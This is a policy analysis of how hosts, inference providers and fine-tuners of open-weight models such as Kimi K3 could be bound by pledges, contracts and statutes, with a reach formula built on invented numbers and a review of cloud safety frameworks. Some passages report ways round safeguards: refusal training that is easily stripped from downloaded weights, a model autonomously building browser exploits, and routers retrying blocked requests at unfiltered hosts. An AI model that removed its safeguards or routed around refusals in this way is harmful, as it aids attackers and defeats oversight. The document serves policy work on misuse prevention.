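# Binding the hosts, inference providers and fine-tuners of open-weight AI models

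## Who handles an open-weight model after its release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and sells access to the outputs. "Open-weight" refers only to availability, so the licence may still restrict what people do with the model. Few open-weight models are open source in the strict sense. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

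The releaser is the developer that first publishes a model's weights. Three other groups, together called the downstream layer, may handle the model after that. Model hubs store the weights and offer them for download. Inference providers run the model on their own computers and sell access to its outputs. Fine-tuners train the model further and may publish the result. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off abusive customers. Duties to take such measures are called deployment obligations, and it is an open question how many of them the downstream layer could fulfil for models whose weights are public.

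### Four routes from releaser to user

One example is Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, published on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), and the files take up 1.56 terabytes on the hub Hugging Face, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

The most direct way to use an open-weight model is to download the files from the hub and run them on hardware the user controls. This is called local inference, and no company stands between the user and the model. Running Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* this way is expensive. Its files are dozens of times larger than an ordinary laptop's memory, and its page on a Dell-branded part of Hugging Face lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as the compatible machine. Smaller models are much easier to run, and some fit on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key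 to Global AI Safety*). A user can also rent bare machines from a cloud company and load the weights onto them. The cloud company has the account and billing details but ordinarily can't see the requests, so for most safety purposes this is like local inference.

The second route is through a specialist inference provider such as Baseten, which offered K3 from the first day. A customer sends text along with an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account, and Baseten's machines send back the model's output. Together AI sells access to the Kimi models in a similar way, including as reserved capacity with a 99% uptime guarantee. The customer never handles the weights. The provider's computers have to process each request in readable form, whether or not the company keeps a record of it.

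The third route is a large cloud company's model catalogue, which can involve two companies. Microsoft lists K3 in Foundry, its catalogue for business customers, but a smaller company, Fireworks AI, runs the model. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft supplies procurement, identity, billing and governance, while Fireworks supplies the inference engine and computing capacity. Microsoft warns customers in the catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, that their data will leave Microsoft's systems and that different data-handling rules will apply. Anyone drafting a duty for "the provider" has to decide which company that means. A customer identity check fits Microsoft best, while a filter on requests belongs with Fireworks, or at least has to work on Fireworks' machines.

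On the fourth route, the user gets a different model from the one the releaser published. A fine-tuner downloads the weights, trains them on new data and uploads the result under a new name. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, gives the examples of Vicuna and the medical model Meditron, both made from Meta's Llama. A model made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing existing models is a derivative model. It can reach users by any of the first three routes, and others can make further derivatives from it. The fine-tuner needs no help from the releaser and may never contact them.

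A company can have more than one role. Moonshot also sells access to K3 through its own platform, which makes it an inference provider for that use. Partnership on AI lists GitHub as a site that shares model components, Civitai as one that lets users run models, and Hugging Face as one that does both. Its later *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, notes that hosts that run inference may be able to monitor usage much as application developers do. It therefore seems better to attach a duty to an activity (storing files, running a model, publishing a derivative) than to a type of company.

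### What each party can see and stop

The table shows what each party is technically able to do. In the hub's row, "gating" means requiring users to identify themselves, accept terms or get approval before they download a model.

| Party | Can see | Can stop | Cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releaser | Its own training and test results; requests to any service it runs itself | Publication, until it happens; customers of its own service | Who runs the downloaded copies, and for what |
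| Model hub | Uploaded files and descriptions; the uploader's account name; the downloader's account, if it gates the model | New downloads from its own site; an uploader's account | What people do with a file after download; private copies |
| Specialist inference provider | Customer account and payment details; requests and outputs | A single request or output; a customer; a model on its service | Who the end users are, if the customer is itself an app; what happens to the outputs |
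| Cloud catalogue | Customer identity and billing; requests and outputs if it runs the model itself | A listing; a customer's access | The content of use, if a partner runs the model |
| Fine-tuner | Its own training data and changes; its own tests | Publication of the derivative, until it happens | Who uses the derivative after others have copied it |

"Can see" here means that the data passes through a party's systems. A provider may still promise its customers not to keep or read their requests, and many businesses would not buy without a promise like this. An account name is also weak evidence of identity, since a hub user can pick any name not already taken.

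Knowledge of a model and knowledge of its use also tend to be held by different parties, which the table does not show. A hub holds the complete files but cannot tell from them how the model will behave. Someone has to run and test the model to find that out, which takes serious hardware for a model the size of K3. An inference provider sees the behaviour constantly, but if a customer brings a derivative to run, the provider may not know which model it came from or what the fine-tuner changed. Partnership on AI warns that responsibility can be overlooked in a chain this complex, and that poor documentation between parties makes this worse.

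### Why the releaser cannot take a model back

Every request to a closed model goes to machines run by the developer or a partner it has chosen, which gives the developer almost all of its control. The developer can add a safety classifier, a separate model that labels requests or outputs as harmful so that the service can block them. It can also review suspicious accounts and ban them, fix a safeguard the day after someone breaks it, or switch the model off. A downloaded copy sends nothing back to the releaser. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that releasing the weights permanently removes these options, because people can copy the model, pass it on and run it on private systems that nobody monitors. Some protection remains in the weights, chiefly the model's training to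 refuse harmful requests. But whoever holds the weights can alter them, and AISI says that such refusals are often easy to reverse. When its staff tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, the built-in safeguards barely got in their way.

The releaser can still limit a model's abilities before publishing the weights. In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ahead of releasing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Such a measure may do more good than any filter added later because it applies to every copy. If testers had found in December that the reduction was too small, though, Moonshot could have published a corrected version but could not have recalled the copies people already had.

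Once a model's weights are released, the releaser can no longer refuse a download or a request, so attention moves downstream. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, describes open weights as splitting up control that a closed developer holds in one place. Hubs and inference providers each hold part of that control. Hubs can still refuse downloads and inference providers can still refuse requests, but only for use that passes through them. The share of use that does so needs a separate estimate.

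### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How urgent this is depends on how soon anyone can download a model with a capability that closed developers now guard. For hacking ability, the most recent estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They add that some models' scores are based on only a few tests.

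In July, AISI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months. Its staff tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks and found it about level with the best closed models of four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its measurements the gap had narrowed. Epoch's later figure of six to seven months is slightly larger, but it doesn't show that the gap widened again, because the two groups used different tests and Epoch's figure is within AISI's range.

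Open-weight models trail closed models by a shorter time in general ability. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The newest comparison is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), made on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts from the day a closed model went on public sale, and notes that the laboratories may have had the same ability privately for some time before that.

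A lag of three to seven months gives defenders some time to prepare, which is how AISI uses the number, but not much. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, without human help, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The test does not show that criminals are doing this, but they could afford to. If a new closed model causes enough alarm to start a negotiation, a downloadable equivalent may arrive before the negotiation ends. Inference providers will probably offer it on the first day, as Baseten did with K3, so the duties in any agreement have to be in force by then.

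### Pledges, contracts and statutes

A duty needs a legal or political instrument to carry it, and the choice of instrument decides who has to comply.

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that covers only the companies that make it. It is enforced mostly through reputation, because journalists, customers and governments can point to the text when a signatory falls short. It also has a little legal weight, at least in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceiving consumers about its practices. Companies can agree on a pledge quickly and across borders, but a host that profits from lax rules has no reason to sign. Partnership on AI's guidance is weaker still, since it recommends what each party "should" or "could" do without asking anyone to commit.

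A contract binds people who accept its terms in exchange for something, such as weights, computing time or an account. Model licences, hubs' terms of service and the terms that cloud customers agree to are all contracts. Courts will enforce them, but usually only for the parties. Partnership on AI notes that typically only the rightsholder, or an agent acting for it, can enforce a model licence. A person harmed by the model therefore cannot normally rely on the licence, and its terms may go unenforced if the releaser does not want to sue.

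Moonshot's licences show what a releaser can ask for. The Kimi K2 licence, which Willison quotes, required any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. That condition concerns branding, but a releaser could attach a safety condition to the same thresholds. For K3, Moonshot's announcement, which the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 carried as *Kimi K3开放日* (Kimi K3 open day), allows free use in internal development and in products for end users, and refers all other uses to the licence. Selling raw access to the model does not obviously fit either category, so an inference provider has to check the licence. A contract's duties pass to the next recipient only if it contains a flow-down clause, which obliges each recipient to impose the same duties on the next.

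A statute binds every person or company that fits its definitions and falls within its territory, and a regulator can enforce it with fines or orders. It is the only instrument here that reaches a hub or provider that would rather not take part. But a law that places a duty on whoever "makes a model available" might cover Microsoft, Fireworks, both or neither, depending on its exact wording, and a hub with no business in the country can often ignore it. Legislatures are also slow compared with a gap of a few months.

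These instruments can also work together. A statute can require hubs to put certain terms in their user agreements. An inference provider that has pledged to prevent a type of misuse can ban it in its customer contracts, which bind customers who never signed the pledge.

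## Estimating how much use passes through companies that can be bound

An agreement can bind every company willing to sign it and still cover little of a model's use. Drafters should estimate the coverage before they write any duties, because the estimate tells them which companies they need and whether duties on providers are worth negotiating for a particular model. The quantity to estimate is reach, the share of a model's use that passes through parties an obligation binds. It is the product of three fractions:

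reach = H × B × S

H is the hosted share of use, which runs through inference providers rather than on machines the user owns or rents. B is the share of hosted use at providers the obligation binds. S is the share of those providers' users who stay after the obligation begins.

The usual unit of use in the formula is the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word on average, because providers bill by the token and so keep count. S should then weight each customer by tokens as well. Displacement occurs when a customer leaves for an unbound provider or local inference, but a customer who moves from one bound provider to another counts as having stayed.

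### A worked example

Suppose H is 0.7, B is 0.6 and S is 0.8. These numbers are invented. Reach is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336, so the obligation covers only about a third of use, even though each factor is at least 0.6. The table shows reach for other values.

| Invented scenario | H | B | S | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 33.6% |
| Ten points more use is hosted | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 38.4% |
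| Bound providers have ten points more of the market | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 39.2% |
| Ten points more users stay | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 37.8% |
| Half of users leave | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 21.0% |
| Nearly all providers are bound, so few users leave | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 59.9% |

Adding ten points to the smallest factor, here B, raises the product most. Negotiators also have more control over B than over the other factors, since they can raise it by getting one more large provider to sign. They can do little about H, which depends mainly on the size of the model and the price of hardware.

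The factors in the formula aren't independent. If nearly every provider has signed, a user who dislikes the duty has few hosted alternatives, so S rises along with B. That is why reach almost doubles in the last row. A pledge with few signatories starts with a small B and then loses users to the many providers that stayed out.

### What router data measure

The best public data on hosted traffic come from routers, companies that pass a developer's request to one of many inference providers. The largest study, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), analysed metadata on more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the router OpenRouter, concentrating on the year to November 2025. The metadata included the model, provider and token count, but not the text. Open-weight models' share of tokens grew over the year to about a third.

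The share has more than doubled since. Open-weight models went from 26.8% of OpenRouter's tokens to 71.7% in a year, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Hugging Face announcement from November. The open-weight share also rose on a competing router run by the web-hosting company Vercel. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts it at 11% of tokens in April, 29% in June and 36% in July. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports 56% for August. The July figure is probably too low, because Vercel counts only four developers as open-weight (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) and so leaves out, for example, OpenAI's open-weight models. Those four developers' models had a much smaller share of spending in July, at 8.6%.

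None of these percentages can be used as H in the formula. They compare open-weight models with closed ones inside the hosted market, whereas H is the share of an open-weight model's total use that is hosted. Router data can't measure H because every request a router handles is hosted. The data do show that hosted open-weight use is now very large, so duties on providers would affect a lot of use.

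The sample is also skewed. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter's data in *Economies of Open Intelligence* because OpenRouter has a limited user base and choice of models, and its figures favour models that lack an API elsewhere. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out business use outside the platform, local use and companies' internal systems.

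Comparing token volumes gives an idea of how much use is missing from OpenRouter's data. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, for open and closed models together, in the week ending 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the inference provider Fireworks said that month that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' customised models alone. By that figure, Fireworks processes at least 280 trillion tokens a week on customised models, more than OpenRouter's total. Lambert, who runs a dashboard of open-model adoption, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" and has not seen the large cloud companies report their open-weight use separately.

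### How concentrated the hosts are

If a few providers handle most hosted traffic, a few signatures will produce a high B. Economists often measure this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. It runs from near 0, for a market split among many tiny firms, to 1 for a monopoly. Some authorities multiply it by 10,000.

Aubakirova and colleagues list the tokens that OpenRouter handled for ten developers of open-weight models, a total of 33.8 trillion. DeepSeek has 14.37 trillion, or 42.5%, which gives a squared share of 0.181. Alibaba's Qwen, with 16.5%, adds 0.027, Meta, with 11.7%, adds 0.014, and the other seven add about 0.015 between them. The index is the sum of these squared shares, about 0.24. About four equal-sized firms would produce the same index (1 divided by 0.24).

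That calculation is for the companies that make the models, and an agreement with hosts needs the same calculation for the companies that run them. The two can differ a lot, since many hosts may run one popular model. Willison notes that seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter when Moonshot published its weights. In the first week of December 2026, one DeepSeek model processed 77.8 trillion tokens, more than half the total for the ten most-used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, but the ranking doesn't show which companies ran it. DeepSeek may have processed some of those tokens itself, in which case B depends on whether DeepSeek signs in its role as a provider.

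OpenRouter could publish the missing figures on each provider's share without revealing anything about customers, because its records identify the provider for each request. Moonshot should know its biggest hosts too, because K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with it. Drafters should ask for these figures early. They could then rank the providers by traffic, add up the shares from the top, and see how many signatures it takes to reach, say, 80%. This running total would be more useful to them than the index. A low index indicates that the list will be long, but not which companies would refuse to sign.

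### How easily users move

S is the hardest factor to estimate because it depends on what people do after a duty begins. Vercel's customers can change models by editing one line of code, and they often do. Vercel found that among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. Changing the host while keeping the same model ought to be even easier, since the outputs should be nearly the same.

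People have much less reason to pay extra for the same K3 from a different company than for a better model. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, but they were comparing different models, so their figure may understate how readily customers would switch hosts over price. Most of the seven early hosts charged exactly what Moonshot did, which may mean that a provider has little room to pass on the cost of a safety classifier.

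Routers can move traffic between providers without users choosing to switch. On 16 November 2026, Hugging Face handed the routing of its inference service to OpenRouter, which spreads requests over more than 80 providers, according to *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026). The router picks a provider for each call by price, speed and reliability, and tries another if the first fails, as quoted in *Hugging Face、OpenRouterと連携 オープンウェイト運用強化* (らぼまる, 2026). A bound provider would therefore lose traffic automatically if a filter made it slower or more expensive. If the router treats a blocked request as a failure, it might send the request to a provider with no filter.

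The same design could also increase reach. An agreement binding OpenRouter could require it to choose only among providers that meet the duty and to treat a safety refusal as final. Customers could still go directly to an unbound provider, but they would have to open an account there and change their code.

Drafters should measure any figure they choose for S against normal turnover. Even in the most loyal groups of new users that Aubakirova and colleagues highlight, only about 40% were still using the same model in the fifth month. If a bound provider loses and gains customers at the usual rates, the duty has displaced nobody. A better test would be to compare traffic at bound and unbound providers before and after the duty starts, or to study a company that tightened its rules alone, as the hub Civitai did under pressure from payment companies.

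### Downloads and local use

Nobody has to report what they do with a model on their own machine, so researchers count downloads instead. Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads.

Even a clean download count doesn't measure usage. An inference provider can serve millions of people from a single download. Some downloads are never used at all, as when a hobbyist downloads ten models and never opens them. Software also inflates the counts. Automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running models, repeatedly download an old model called OPT-125M that hardly anyone uses. To limit this effect, Longpre and colleagues often count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, but they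 still describe download figures as "at best proxies for real usage".

Downloads and tokens give very different rankings of the most used models. By August 2026, no model released that year had reached the top 25 by downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises the hub's own figures. Models with under 1 billion parameters had taken 83% of all downloads to date. On Vercel's router, by contrast, 81% of July's tokens went to models that had not been available there six months earlier. The two measures differ partly because many popular downloads are small tools for sorting text or images. Text generators made up only about a fifth of 2025 downloads in the sample of heavily downloaded models that Longpre and colleagues examined closely.

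The download data offers one clue about local use. LM Studio is an application for running models on a personal computer, and a group called lmstudio-community repackages models for it, often in compressed form. This group's files accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest share of any developer. DeepSeek came next with 9.6%. This means many people at least download recent models to run at home.

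Counting users of local tools would not show how much use bypasses these companies either. Ollama, another popular tool, began as a way to run models locally, but its version of K3 runs on Ollama's own servers and requires a paid subscription, as iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* explains. Ollama is an inference provider for K3, so an agreement could bind it like any other.

The choice of unit can change H greatly. If a million people each generated 10,000 tokens a day on their laptops (again, invented numbers), they would produce 10 billion tokens a day in total. Fireworks' 40 trillion is 4,000 times as much. H could therefore be close to 1 when measured in tokens, even if a large share of the people using open-weight models didn't go through any company that can be bound. Tokens are a reasonable unit for a duty meant to cover ordinary commercial use, but the number of people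 who can avoid the duty matters more if its purpose is to stop a rare and serious misuse.

### How hardware limits local use

The memory a model needs puts a limit on who can run it. To a first approximation:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. Quantization compresses a model by using fewer bits for each parameter, usually with some loss of quality. The formula covers only the parameters, and the machine needs more memory for the text it is processing.

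| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 20 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 700 GB |

K3's files total 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot has already done most of the compression that people normally use to fit a model on a smaller machine. K3 activates only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, but this mainly saves computation. The next token may need different parameters, so the machine has to keep all of them quickly accessible. iGeeksBlog reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, by contrast, runs offline on a suitably equipped Mac.

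For a model as big as K3, publishing the weights mostly adds companies that host it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it ran out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that open weights let a developer draw on computing capacity other companies have already built. A provider duty can bind those companies, so H is probably high for such a model, although it will exclude use by large firms and governments with their own data centres.

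Provider duties look much less effective for a 20-billion-parameter model, because anyone with a good laptop can run it themselves and lose only some speed and convenience. Aubakirova and colleagues saw small models lose share on OpenRouter in 2025, but they warn that these are the models people most often run themselves, so total use may have grown. If a small model has a dangerous ability, the safeguards have to come mostly from the releaser before publication, with some help from the hubs that distribute it. Models of around 70 billion parameters are an intermediate case, since they fit on an expensive laptop when quantized to 4 bits, but many people will still prefer to pay a host.

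The line between these cases shifts over time. Longpre and colleagues found that, in the closely examined sample of popular models, quantized ones rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Yet compression alone won't bring K3 to ordinary users, since even at 2 bits per parameter it would need 700 GB. A laptop's 64 GB of memory would have to double between four and five times to hold the current files. Improvements in smaller models put more pressure on H. An ability that needs a data centre this year may later fit in a much smaller model, and then the same duty on the same providers will cover less of the risk. A duty scoped by parameter count would miss those smaller models, so it would be safer to scope it by tested ability and to recalculate reach whenever a smaller model passes the test.

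### Would dangerous users run the models themselves?

Average reach may overstate how much malicious use the duty covers, because people planning crimes have the most reason to avoid a provider that reads requests. In the worked example, suppose that only 30% of malicious use is hosted and only 30% of malicious users at bound providers stay. With B still at 0.6, the duty would reach 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.054, or about a twentieth, of malicious use, compared with a third of all use.

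It is hard to say how realistic such numbers are. The closest evidence concerns people who want fewer restrictions for legal purposes. Roleplay made up about 52% of open-weight tokens in the OpenRouter study, and Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that lighter content filters are part of the attraction. Adult content accounted for 15.4% of roleplay tokens across all models, open and closed. So many people with a reason to avoid filters, and some reason to want privacy, still use a hosted service. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because these users had found hosts that would serve them and had no need to leave, and because people writing fantasy stories are a poor guide to how criminals behave.

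For a large model, using an unbound provider is also far easier than running the model at home, which is the alternative assumed in the objection. There may be dozens of unbound providers to choose from. Rare modified models are available from providers too. Featherless, for example, advertises more than 6,700 hosted models and aims to offer every public model on Hugging Face by the end of 2026. The availability of unbound providers makes B more important for malicious use than for ordinary use, because a determined person will look for the one host that didn't sign.

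If every host signed, the objection would be strongest for small models and for well-funded groups. No duty on providers would reach a person running a 20-billion-parameter model on a laptop. A criminal gang or a state that wants K3 can rent the 64 accelerators it needs for $192 an hour, assuming a price of $3 per accelerator per hour. It would also need someone who can set up a model across that many chips, which rules out many impulsive or unskilled users but few professionals.

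## Checking whether existing safety pledges cover models made by others

For a model as large as K3, the effect of a duty on hosts depends mostly on which hosts it binds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run three of the largest clouds, and all three have made public promises about AI safety. Whether those promises cover the models they host for other developers depends on the wording of each one. A company that promises to test the models it develops can keep that promise while selling access to another developer's untested model.

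### How to read a pledge for scope

The first thing to check is who signed the pledge and for which part of its business. Amazon develops its own models, including the Nova family, and sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary report on its safety practices, describes the company as both a developer and a deployer of AI but then focuses on Nova.

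Whether a pledge covers models made by others depends most on how it describes the models. The table shows how five common phrases apply to K3. The third column is for cases where the signatory lists K3 in its catalogue but another company runs it, as Fireworks does for Microsoft.

| The pledge covers | Signatory runs K3 | Partner runs K3 | Customer runs K3 on rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models we develop | No | No | No |
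| Our models | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Models we develop and deploy | Unclear | Probably not | No |
| Models we deploy | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| Models we make available | Yes | Yes | Only if the weights came from the signatory's catalogue |

The phrase "develop and deploy" could mean only models that the company both develops and deploys, which leaves out K3, or every model that it either develops or deploys, which includes K3 if the company runs it. A company under pressure will choose the narrower reading.

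A pledge also has a threshold, which sets how capable a model must be for the duty to apply. A threshold tied to the most advanced models can leave out open-weight ones. The Seoul commitments of 2024, for instance, define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in Raschka's comparison, so a host could argue that it has never been a frontier model, even if it can do something that caused alarm when a closed model first did it. A threshold defined by a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, avoids this problem.

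The last question is who checks that the signatory keeps its pledge. If only its own staff do, outsiders will learn of a failure when the company chooses to report it or when something goes wrong.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names Amazon, Google and Microsoft among them, along with Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), which made GLM-5.3. Each company was to publish a framework stating which risks it would not tolerate and what it would do if a model approached them. Each sets its own thresholds and mostly checks itself, using outside evaluators where it thinks this appropriate.

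The promises concern "their frontier AI models and systems", as recorded in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. On an ordinary reading, GLM-5.3 is Z.ai's model even when Amazon sells access to it. But a hosted service that combines GLM-5.3 with a filter and an account system could arguably count as one of Amazon's "systems". Each signatory decides in its own framework how to carry out the commitments, and so far none of the three clouds has clearly chosen that wider reading.

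Z.ai's signature commits the company to assess GLM-5.3 before publishing it and to manage the risks of its own service, but it places no duty on Baseten or Featherless if they run the same weights.

### The White House Accord

Neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it. The six signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 3 December, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and the other five signatories met White House officials to set dates for carrying out the accord.

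The Accord has stronger checks than the Seoul commitments. Signatories should have internal controls, a team that tests them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. At the December meeting, they agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. The Accord has no penalties, and Trump described it to reporters as morally binding.

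The Accord's scope is much less helpful for covering models made by others. Its controls are for companies "training and deploying frontier models", another phrase with an ambiguous "and". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) also quotes the signatories' declaration that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Of the three large cloud providers, only Google is bound by the Accord, and its auditor could examine every control on Gemini, Google's own model, without looking at the other developers' models that Google hosts.

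The US government's voluntary review of new frontier models doesn't fill this gap, because it reportedly exempts open-weight models from US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). A host would therefore have no government tests of such a model to rely on.

### The companies' own frameworks

Amazon's framework has the clearest scope. In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon promises not to deploy "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" beyond certain thresholds without suitable safeguards. A model crosses a threshold if it could:

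- guide a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- enable a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them; or
- fully automate the research behind other dangerous models.

If a model crosses a threshold, the Amazon staff who run the tests report it to the head of the model's development team, the chief security officer and lawyers. Senior leaders then decide whether to launch the model. The evaluation nonprofit METR commented on the framework while Amazon was writing it, but Amazon alone makes the launch decision.

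Under this scope, Amazon presumably has to run these tests on Ergo, its own open-weight model, but the framework would not require any tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro if Amazon added it to Bedrock. In Raschka's comparison, however, K3.1 Pro trails the closed models by only about half as much time as Ergo does.

Amazon's list of safety measures also shows how much a host could do for someone else's model. A host couldn't redo the model's original training, so it couldn't adopt Amazon's screening of training data or its work to make models resist harmful fine-tuning. But it could filter requests and outputs and have a procedure for responding to incidents. Amazon promises both for its own models, and both would work for any model on Bedrock. Its promises to protect weights from theft serve no purpose for a model that anyone can download.

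Microsoft's wording is less definite. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company tracks abilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. The framework places this work within a broader programme for models and systems "developed and deployed by" Microsoft, so whether K3 is included again depends on whether "and" means that Microsoft must have done both. Even if deployment alone is enough, Microsoft could answer that Fireworks deploys K3 and that Microsoft only lists it.

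Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* that Microsoft recently reorganised its internal Responsible AI Standard around models, platform services and applications. This may offer a better way to cover models made by others, because a rule for platform services could apply to the whole of Foundry, whoever made the models in it. However, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) speaks of empowering customers who build on the company's platforms to develop and deploy AI responsibly, which suggests that Microsoft expects them to do some of the work.

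Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, is narrower still. It would require Microsoft's own models to accept shutdown and put human control ahead of finishing a task. Microsoft could train its own models to behave this way, but it could make K3 do so only by fine-tuning it and offering the changed version. The code therefore leaves out every model in Foundry that Microsoft didn't train, and a customer who switches from a Microsoft model to K3 within Foundry loses the code's protection.

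Google's promises are in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Before the general release of a model that reaches one of these levels, an internal body has to approve a written case that the model is safe enough. Google wrote the framework for models it builds, such as Gemini. The framework doesn't require such a case before Google Cloud offers a model from DeepSeek or Moonshot in its catalogue, Model Garden.

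### How the clouds treat other developers' models

A company may review a model that its pledges don't clearly cover, as Microsoft did with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. R1 was released on 20 January 2025, and it was an early test because demand was high and there was little time to review it. Microsoft added it to its catalogue nine days later. The company announced that it had red-teamed the model (attacked it as a hostile user would) and run safety evaluations, and that a content filter would be on by default, although customers could opt out. But the announcement didn't include the results or any standard that R1 had needed to meet.

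A standard would have been useful, because R1's own safeguards were weak. In *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025), Cisco reported that R1 blocked none of 50 harmful test prompts. Most of the protection for a Foundry customer's users therefore came from Microsoft's filter, which the customer could switch off.

Some of the checks that cloud providers run are meant to protect customers from sabotaged models. Microsoft scans prominent Foundry models for malware, backdoors and tampering, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*, which describes a Microsoft post from March 2025. Google has described similar scans for Model Garden. These scans do not show whether a customer could use a clean model to write malware, which is what the frontier pledges are about.

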